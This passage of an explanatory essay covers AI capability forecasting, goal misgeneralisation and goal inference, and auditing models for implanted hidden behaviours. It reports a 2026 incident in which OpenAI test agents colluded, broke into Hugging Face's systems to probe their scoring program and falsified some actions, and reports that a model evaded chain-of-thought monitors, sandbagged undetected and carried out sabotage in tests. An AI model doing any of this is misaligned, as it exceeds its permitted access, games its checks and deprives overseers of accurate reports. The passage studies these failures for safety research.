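Even perfect elicitation gives only a lower bound if the model passes nearly everything in the test. The best-known example is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it works. Skilled people do software tasks while METR times them, and an AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve for the probability of success that falls as the human time t increases:

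P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b log t)))

The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which this probability is one half, which happens when log t = a/b. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them.

To locate that point, METR needs long tasks that the agent fails. In May 2026 it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. If horizons double every four months, going from the lower end of the interval to the upper end would take almost eleven months.

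The estimate for the previous leader, Claude Opus 4.6, had the same problem. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports it as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The two models' intervals overlap so much that the test can hardly show which is better. Lee also points out that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. Human times are another weak point, because METR takes them mostly from successful attempts. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the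 horizons by 28% to 47%.

METR published a new round of tests in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also becoming more difficult. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new round adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a press report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This evidence is second-hand, but it suggests that the 16-hour limit mostly reflected the old tasks.

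### Whether it will succeed on one particular item

A 50% time horizon of two hours could mean that the agent always solves half of all two-hour tasks and always fails the other half, or that it has an even chance on each one. METR says the truth is in between. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

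This determines how much a forecaster could gain by learning more about the task. If, for illustration, the agent's success rate is exactly 50% on every task in the mixed group, the forecast for a task picked at random is 50%, with a total variance of 0.25. Differences between tasks account for 0.167 of this, and chance variation between runs accounts for the other 0.083. A forecaster who knew which group a task belonged to would remove two thirds of the variance without any change to the agent.

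Six runs give only a rough indication of which group a task belongs to, since a task with a true success rate of 80% has a 26% chance of producing six successes in a row. A new task has no earlier runs, so the bookkeeper needs a way to predict success from the task itself.

Zhou, Moreno-Casares and colleagues made this kind of forecasting a research programme in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which argues that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), from many of the same researchers, offers a concrete method. It starts from the observation that a small change in a task can change the outcome greatly, so a benchmark average is a poor predictor of the result on the next item.

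The method describes each item using 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, attention, and knowledge of the natural sciences. *Scales++* (2025), which reuses most of these scales to choose smaller test sets, explains that a language model rates each item from 0 to 5 on every scale, following a written rubric. Reconciling a year of accounts might get a high rating for attention, a moderate one for quantitative reasoning, and 0 for natural science. Researchers can then set a model's ability level on each scale at the demand level where its success rate drops to about half. Finally, they train a second program, called an assessor, to predict success on an item from its demand ratings and how hard the answer is to guess.

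Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, reported that the assessor was about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, two leading models of 2024. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the models succeed, because if a model gets 85% of the items right, predicting success every time will be 85% accurate. More impressively, the assessor also predicted results on benchmarks it had not seen, and did so better than methods that work from the raw text. But most of the items were questions with short answers, and a long agent task can fail in many more ways.

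AI systems' ability in actual work is very uneven, which makes a method like this valuable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update on the company's own use of coding agents, reports that these agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, 35% of tasks launching them, and 25% of tasks writing the code that serves models to users. Overall, they succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Doubling the length of the task made much less difference than changing the kind of task.

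High general scores don't remove this unevenness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that rank highest on its own capabilities index. Newsroom America reports that models in METR's November tests had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

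In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that AI agents are 80% reliable on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to each project, and Naam accepts that an expert who knows the field might be up to ten times faster. The rest is harder to dismiss, and it is a good reason not to assume that agents can handle office tasks as long as those in the benchmark. But everyday use also tests agents under only one kind of elicitation, the instructions that busy staff happen to write, so Naam's figures are better evidence of what companies get from their agents today than of the best those agents could do.

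### What the next model will be able to do

Developers can predict a future model's training loss quite well. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a higher loss means worse predictions. It falls smoothly as developers use more computing power for training, and OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

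Forecasting a model's loss isn't enough to predict when a particular skill will appear, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. As an invented example, suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 5% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by about 2.9, but the average loss falls by only 0.0003, so the loss curve looks the same even though the model has learned to add.

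*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On tasks such as three-digit arithmetic, models performed at about the level of random guessing across a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often come from how researchers score the answers. For example, if a ten-token answer counts only when every token is right, and each token is independently right with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

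| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Steady progress in the left column looks like a sudden breakthrough in the right one. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, they showed that many reported jumps became smooth improvements.

Many apparent jumps in ability come from the way tests are scored, but they can still matter in practice. A customer who needs a correct sum can't use an answer with nine correct digits out of ten. Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found that performance on certain tasks stays at the level of guessing until the loss falls below a threshold, even with smooth measures. Training small models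 directly on a task can sometimes give early warning of a jump. Snell, Wallace and colleagues did this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), but could predict jumps only in models with up to about four times the computing power. Few people now think that large models must improve in sudden jumps, but nobody can reliably predict when a given skill will become good enough to use.

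Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has also come from reinforcement learning, which the loss on ordinary text does not track, so forecasters tend to extend trends in test results instead. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time of METR's horizons changes by less than 10% however one treats the human times, so the trend is more certain than any single point on it. But equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that they hardly get more difficult for AI systems between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

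Forecasts from these trends have recently been too low. In early 2026 a forecaster who works at METR gave a median estimate of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, and a month later wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. For problems that models solve without writing out any working, another forecast's median was that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes already, though the estimate is rough because the model solves nearly all the tasks in the set. In Naam's comparison, however, forecasts that applied benchmark trends to real work were far too high. A benchmark trend is evidence about future scores on similar tasks, and weaker evidence about jobs that resemble those tasks less.

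### Why absence is harder to show than presence

One genuine success shows that a system can do a task at least sometimes, and a few dozen runs will show how often. To show that it can't, a tester would have to rule out every method of elicitation, including those nobody has invented yet. Repeating the same test doesn't help much, because 300 straight failures put the success rate below about 1% only for the harness and prompts used. If that harness deletes the model's memory after every move, the next 300 runs will fail for the same reason.

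A tester learns more by varying the method and looking at how the attempts fail. Misunderstanding the problem in every transcript is better evidence of a missing skill than running out of time or getting an error from a broken tool. METR uses a small set of practice tasks to find and fix such accidental failures before the main test. If the tester can retrain the model, it also helps to train it on good worked answers, which often recovered the skills that Greenblatt and colleagues had hidden. Testing the simpler skills that the task requires is useful too. An assistant that can't match a single invoice to a payment, even after training on examples, is very unlikely to reconcile a year of accounts.

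None of this proves that a skill is absent, but it can support a limited claim, for example that a skilled team with the model's weights, a hundred worked examples and two weeks could not get the model to do the task. The claim may need revising when a better harness appears. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, for instance, two settings that OpenAI already used in its own products tripled a model's score.

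## Why does behaviour leave an AI system's goal uncertain?

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing a goal into them. In reinforcement learning, they write a reward function that scores the system's actions, and a training program adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. Because the reward depends only on behaviour, a system would earn the same reward with either of two goals that lead to the same actions in every training situation. Something other than the reward must then determine which goal the system ends up with.

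### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with a simple video game called CoinRun. A character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent scored 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

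This is called goal misgeneralisation. The system's capabilities carry over to the new situation, but it pursues a different goal from the one that training rewarded. The reward function contained no mistake, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin much more often in the test. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with another method, in which the agent kept learning in the test levels without receiving reward information there.

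It is hard to know in advance how much variety in training is enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. Spreading the cheese over a region near the corner helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, the reward during training was a yellow diagonal line, so the training did not determine whether colour or shape mattered. When given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases.

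An agent can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to its reward. In a third game, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

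The same ambiguity can arise in language models. If people rate a chatbot's answers during training, the goals "tell the truth" and "tell people what they like to hear" earn similar ratings whenever the raters like the truth. If an automatic check grades a coding agent, "solve the task" and "pass the check" earn the same reward as long as the agent passes only by solving the task. An agent that cheats the check still scores well, whereas the CoinRun agent scored badly in the test, so in the coding case the reward itself was faulty.

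### Why complete knowledge of behaviour is not enough

Observers can test candidate goals by watching the system in situations where those goals call for different actions, but what they conclude about its goal depends on what they assume about its competence. If the shopping assistant recommends the more expensive kettle even though the cheaper one would suit the customer better, its goal appears to be the shop's profit. But the assistant might be trying to serve the customer and be bad at judging kettles.

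Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved how serious this problem is. They were writing about human preferences, but the mathematics applies to any policy. Let π be the policy, which gives an action for every situation. Let R be a reward function, which here represents what the agent wants. A planner p is whatever turns wants into actions, including all the agent's mistakes and biases. A pair of planner and reward explains the behaviour if

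p(R) = π.

If the assistant always recommends the more expensive kettle, at least four pairs explain it.

| Planner | Reward | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 for the expensive kettle, 0 for the cheap one | Expensive |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for the expensive kettle, 0 for the cheap one | Expensive |
| Ignores the reward and follows a fixed rule | 0 for both | Expensive |
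| Tries to pick the highest reward but mistakes price for quality | 1 for the kettle that suits the customer, 0 for the other | Expensive |

The first three rows work for any policy. The first uses a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 for everything else. The second flips the sign of both the reward and the planner, and the two changes cancel out. The third uses a planner that always returns π, so it explains the behaviour equally well with any reward function.

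More observation cannot help, because the proof starts with an observer who already knows the entire policy and can predict every action, and all the pairs still fit. In CoinRun, moving the coin separated two goals only because everyone assumed that the agent was competent at pursuing whichever goal it had.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by K, the length of the shortest program that produces a pair, and show that this doesn't help either. Start with any pair (p, R) that explains the behaviour. A program containing it can compute π with one short instruction, "apply p to R". Another short instruction turns π into a planner that ignores reward and always returns π. Writing that planner as p_π, we get

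K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every pair that fits, where c is a small constant. So no explanation can be much simpler than the one in which the agent wants nothing. Similarly, if a sensible explanation exists, flipping both signs gives one that is about equally simple and has exactly the opposite wants. An assistant that acted on those would work against the person it was meant to help.

The argument has two weak points. First, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the sensible pair could be the shortest. Second, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account of a human is far more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify every bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The conjecture may well be false for some AI systems, such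 as a chess program that searches for winning moves. But the sign-flipped pair doesn't depend on the conjecture and is enough to show that simplicity alone can't identify a goal.

Identifying the goal requires an assumption about the planner or the reward that doesn't come from the observations. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. A common one is that the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it takes each action with probability proportional to exp(value), where the value is how much reward the action leads to. This rules out an agent that always picks the worst option. But if an agent makes the same mistake every time, someone using this assumption would wrongly infer that it wanted the mistake. People often agree about each other's motives, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share normative assumptions.

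With an AI system, testers can at least gather separate evidence for the assumption they need about its competence. If the assistant correctly identifies the better kettle whenever someone asks it directly, incompetence is a poor explanation of its recommendations. Whether the assistant is incompetent or serves the shop also matters in practice, because the two explanations lead to different forecasts once the planner changes. If the next version is better at judging kettles, an assistant that serves the customer will start to recommend the cheaper one, while an assistant that serves the shop will not.

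### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an agent's internal workings may reveal a goal that its behaviour can't. Suppose, for example, that Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She might be calling because she wants to win money and thinks, from her cards, that she probably will. Or she might want Bob to win, to flatter him, and think from his confident manner that he will. If we could read her algorithm and saw that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above 50%, we would conclude that she wants the money. This inference only works if the parts of the algorithm mean what their names suggest, and the parts of a neural network aren't named.

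The CoinRun agent shows how looking inside a system can mislead. It had an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, and they did not discernibly change when the coin was absent. Anyone who looked only at the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable, and the agent ran straight through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

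Testing methods of this kind requires models whose hidden tendencies are already known. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as agreeing too readily with the user, opposing AI regulation, or secretly favouring a particular country. The models do not admit to the behaviour when asked. To compare investigative tools, the researchers also built an AI agent that examines the models with different sets of tools. They found that a tool that works well on its own may not help the agent much, and that it can reveal the right clue without leading the agent to the right conclusion.

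*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares a model with the version from before its final training. One method subtracts the old weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) from the new ones and keeps only the strongest pattern in the difference, which isolates the implanted behaviour. Another method, which needs no access to the weights, generates text by exaggerating the differences between the two models' token scores.

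These methods are promising, but finding an implanted behaviour is easier than auditing an ordinary model. An implanted behaviour comes from a short, separate stage of training, and the changes it made were concentrated in a narrow part of the weight difference. A goal that formed gradually during the main training might be spread much more widely, with no earlier version of the model to subtract. Finding a behaviour also doesn't fully identify the goal behind it, since a model could oppose AI regulation for several reasons.

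### Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files, and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Much of what the agents did was on record, so it was harder to establish why they had done it than what they had done.

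The agents were taking a test in which each had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and hand in a piece of data as proof. The test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, although an obvious guess is that they wanted to steal the answers. An AI system classified the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning when they joined the attack, and most agents gave several.

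| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The table alone can't separate the top two motives, because at least 86 of the 100 agents must have expressed both. The circumstances are better evidence. Many agents' reasoning treated their tasks as impossible, so there was no legitimate solution to steal. They had also already worked out the data they had to hand in. They still needed a way to make it look as if they had obtained the data through the specified flaw, because they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and check.

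In fact OpenAI ran no such check, and an agent could have passed simply by handing in the data. An observer who assumed the agents knew this would have been baffled by the attack or would have looked for an entirely different goal. To infer a goal from behaviour, one needs to know what the agent believes as well as how competent it is.

It is much less clear why the agents tried so hard to pass, or whether all of them did. Some risked ruining their own task by running experiments to gain information for the group, which looks like concern for the other agents. But many of these agents had already concluded that their own runs were spoiled. One wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent deleted its own experiment because the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. The agents may also have taken each other's messages as instructions. According to one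 researcher, training had taught them to collaborate with other agents in certain cases.

The best way to choose between these explanations would be to run the agents again under different conditions, such as telling them that nobody will check their transcripts. METR could not do this because OpenAI had deactivated the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. The inquiry also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

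The evidence about motives also has problems. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and that model was itself the remaining 5% or so of the attackers. They found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they did not have time to check its classification of motives in detail. About 7% of the transcripts also contained actions that the agents had falsified, although all the cases the researchers found were small tests. The conclusion about the scoring program is still fairly convincing because it explains why the agents began the attack after they had worked out the data they needed to hand in, but the evidence for any deeper goal is weak.

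### Do current models have goals at all?

One could object that the search for a language model's goal is misguided because the model may have no stable goal, only habits that appear in particular contexts. It learns from text by countless people with different aims, and it can play many roles. According to *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research from early 2026, models almost never scheme (pursue a hidden aim by deception) in realistic settings, but one snippet in the prompt or a change of tools can make scheming far more common. An aim that depends on one snippet looks more like part of a role than a stable goal.

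The Hugging Face incident gives this view some support. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% soon joined in, which suggests that the other agents strongly influenced them. But a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version of the report, cites an agent that refused to take part and described what another agent was doing as malicious.

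A more theoretical form of the objection is that "goal" is hard to define usefully. If a system's goal is anything that its behaviour in training appears to serve, nearly every system has so many goals that knowing them barely helps us predict what it will do in a new situation. We could instead define a goal as one simple outcome that the system pursues everywhere. Knowing such a goal would allow strong predictions, but there is little reason to think that today's models have one. It might be better to drop the word and say what we expect the system to do in a given situation, and why.

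The best reply is that a goal is worth attributing when it predicts behaviour in situations the observer hasn't seen yet. In CoinRun, "go right" passed this test when the agent ran through the wall, and "reach the wall" failed it. The goal doesn't have to govern everything the system does. Knowing that a colleague wants a promotion helps us predict which projects she will volunteer for, even though she wants other things too.

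In this invented example, a shopping assistant may have no goal at all. It has only worked in a shop where the more profitable of two products is listed first. Its owners test it in five new shops where the more profitable product is listed second. Suppose it recommends the more profitable product 90% of the time if its goal is profit, 10% if it habitually recommends whatever is listed first, and 50% if it has no stable preference. The table gives the probability of two possible results under each hypothesis.

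| Result in five new shops | Profit | First on the list | No stable preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable product five times | 59.0% | 0.001% | 3.1% |
| Profitable product three times | 7.3% | 0.8% | 31.3% |

Five out of five is strong evidence for the profit goal. Three out of five still favours profit over the habit by nine to one, so an observer who considered only those two hypotheses would become more confident that the assistant pursues profit. But "no stable preference" fits that result more than four times as well as profit does. Observers trying to identify a system's goal should therefore also consider the possibility that it doesn't have one.

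Langosco and colleagues put the same idea into a formal definition. They compare the probability of the observed behaviour under a range of goal-directed agents with its probability under a range of devices, which simply follow fixed rules:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) × prior(d)

Here τ is the sequence of situations and actions, R is a possible goal, d is a possible fixed rule, and each prior is the weight the observer gives to that possibility beforehand. Goal misgeneralisation means the reward is low in the new situation but the behaviour still fits the agents better than the devices. In a small grid world, a policy that went to its target's old location had a probability above 99.9% of being an agent. A policy that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved had a probability of about 7%.

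The calculation depends on the priors, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, and quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. For language models, people have to make the comparison more informally. Even an informal comparison offers some protection against explaining behaviour after the fact, when an observer can always invent a goal that fits everything a system has done so far.

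### What reduces the uncertainty

The most useful step is to list the candidate goals and find a situation where they lead to different actions. The tester should also check separately that the system understands the situation and can act on each goal, and should consider that the model may behave differently when it notices a test. Examining the model's internals can suggest goals that nobody had thought of, which the tester can then test in new situations, such as the passable wall in CoinRun.

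Written reasoning is a third source of evidence. Models often work through a problem in text, called the chain of thought, before they act, and they can state an aim outright there. Without it, METR would have found it very hard to learn that the agents expected a check that didn't exist. But this source is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

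OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in ordinary text, and it reports that Astra is better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Better behaviour may explain the drop, but if the monitors that raise the flags rely on the chain of thought, some of the drop could come from reasoning that reveals less. Monitorability also fell outside the tests of instructed evasion. The system card, as *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes it, reports decreases on OpenAI's standard monitorability tests, and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's description of the overall decrease as "substantial".

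Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more of its work without writing anything. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' fear that other companies will extend the technique until nobody can read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning monitorable. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

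## Can we predict what a more capable agent achieves without predicting its moves?

As Eagle's chess example showed, a weak player can predict that a far stronger one will win without predicting the moves. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains what it means in such a case to believe that one player is stronger. He imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, playing Mr. G, a grandmaster who isn't a contender for the world title. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. He would predict either player's next move by looking for the best move he could find himself, so he would make the same prediction for both in any given position. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his prediction of the result, in which Kasparov is more likely to win.

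In another of his examples, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. At each junction he can't tell whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on, but he is confident they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived elsewhere in the city and took a different route.

The forecast that a friend will get his passenger to the airport is unusual because it doesn't help predict any of the turns he will take. By contrast, if a coin turns over once a minute, the rule that gives its face after 100 minutes also gives its face after 7. The airport forecast doesn't require knowing where the car started. It depends on three beliefs about the friend: he wants his passenger to catch the flight, he can plan a route, and he knows the city well enough.

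### A player who moves at random

Yudkowsky also imagined a player who draws each move at random from an observer's forecast of Kasparov's moves. If the observer gives a bishop move 30%, the random player makes it with 30% probability. If her forecast is well calibrated, meaning that the moves she gives 30% happen about 30% of the time, the two players' next moves are equally uncertain to her, but she should still expect Kasparov to win and the random player to lose.

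Suppose, for example, that at a critical point the observer sees two moves, one with a knight and one with a bishop, that look equally good to her. One is sound and the other loses the game. Kasparov always knows which is which, but the observer gives each move a 50% probability, so the random player in effect tosses a fair coin.

| | Knight move is sound | Bishop move is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Kasparov moves the knight | 50% | 0% |
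| Kasparov moves the bishop | 0% | 50% |
| Random player moves the knight | 25% | 25% |
| Random player moves the bishop | 25% | 25% |

Each player moves the knight half the time, but only Kasparov's choice depends on which move is sound. If a game contains ten such positions, Kasparov picks the sound move in all of them, and the random player does so once in 1,024 games.

The law of total variance separates the two cases. If the knight move counts as 1 and the bishop move as 0, the variance is 0.25 for both players. The hypotheses are about which move is sound. Kasparov's variance lies entirely between hypotheses, so a strong adviser could remove it by telling the observer which move was sound. The same advice would not improve the observer's forecast for the random player, whose variance lies entirely within hypotheses.

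A surprising move also means different things depending on the player. If Kasparov makes a move to which the observer gave a 1% probability, she should suspect that it is stronger than it looks, because he probably wouldn't have chosen it otherwise. The same move from the random player is probably bad.

The random player is weak because the observer knows little about chess. A careful forecaster would give terrible moves almost no probability, so the random player would almost never make them, but neither move in the example looks terrible. Small probabilities also add up, since a 1% chance of a blunder on each move gives a 33% chance of at least one in 40 moves. If Kasparov forecast his own moves, a random player using those forecasts would be very strong, because Kasparov would be hesitating mostly between good moves.

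### What the forecast depends on

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure of a more capable agent's moves but confident of the result. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who once proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, gives the related principle that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Someone who could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play at least as well by making those moves. So programmers who want a chess program stronger than themselves have to accept that they can't predict its exact moves without a machine's help.

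An observer can confidently predict the result only if they know the agent's goal and the agent is capable enough to achieve it. The principle that the observer can't predict the agent's moves also requires a domain where the agent can still find better moves than the observer can.

The known goal matters most. Let g be a possible goal and o an outcome. The forecast of the outcome is

P(o) = Σ_g P(g) × P(o | g).

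Suppose the passenger is only 60% sure that her friend is driving to the airport, because he might be taking her to a surprise party instead. The table uses invented numbers to show her forecast of reaching the airport, assuming he never ends up there by accident.

| | Certain of the friend's goal | 60% sure of the friend's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Friend reaches his destination 70% of the time | 70% | 42% |
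| Friend reaches his destination 99% of the time | 99% | 59.4% |

However well the friend drives, her forecast can't rise above 60%. If she is certain of the wrong goal, his skill makes her forecast worse, because a good driver will reliably take her to the party and she will miss the flight. Similarly, a grandmaster who wants his young daughter to win will lose to her far more reliably than a beginner would.

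This problem is easy to miss in chess because everyone knows the players' goal. The goals of trained AI systems are much harder to establish. For example, an observer who thought the CoinRun agent's goal was to reach the coin would have wrongly predicted that it would succeed in the new levels.

To predict that an agent will succeed, we also need to know that it is capable enough for the task and the opposition. If two equally strong grandmasters play each other, the weak player can predict neither the moves nor the winner. Surprising moves also don't show that an agent is capable. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a program can surprise people by searching options that they find hard to handle, even if it is less competent than they are overall. A beginner can't predict the moves of a program that picks legal moves at random, but she can be confident that she will beat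 it.

In a simple enough domain, the agent has no better moves left to find. Even a perfect noughts-and-crosses player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. But the agent may have options outside the domain. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of a program that uses its own circuits as a radio, reaches the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its human opponent. In a real case, OpenAI's agents were supposed to break into a practice program but broke into Hugging Face instead.

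In richer domains, people may fail to recognise a good move even when they see it. Arbital has an example in which someone in the 11th century wants to cool a house and is shown a sketch of an air conditioner. They would understand running cool river water over nearby surfaces, but they wouldn't see why the air conditioner would work, because they don't know the physics behind it. Someone checking a more capable agent's plan in advance could be in the same position, so their failure to see how the plan would succeed is only weak evidence that it won't.

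### Pinballs and thermostats

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that predictable results don't require intelligence. Nobody can calculate a pinball's path off all the bumpers, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom.

The best reply in the discussion is that an observer who knows how likely a pinball is to go left or right at each bumper can calculate that it will reach the bottom, without considering what the ball or the machine is trying to do. Kasparov's win can't be calculated from the observer's probabilities for his moves, because the random player moves with the same probabilities and loses. A pinball also doesn't adjust to obstacles. If somebody blocks the hole, the ball comes to rest somewhere else, whereas the friend who finds a road closed takes another road to the same destination.

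The thermostat is a harder case because it adjusts to changes. A commenter who works with control systems noted that he can set his thermostat to 20°C and predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and the number of guests. He saw nothing mysterious about this, since the system selects whatever action will produce the result, and an observer who knows the result doesn't need to know the actions.

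He is right, and his point shows that Vingean uncertainty combines two claims. The first is that we can predict an end without predicting the steps, which is true of thermostats, drivers and chess champions. The second is that we can't predict the steps because the agent is better than we are at choosing them. That isn't true of the thermostat, since anyone who knew its rule and the room's temperature could predict whether the heating was about to come on. The thermostat also works in only a narrow range of circumstances. If the boiler breaks down, it will keep signalling the boiler to turn on, while a person might borrow a heater or go to a neighbour's house.

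### Does predicting an agent mean matching it?

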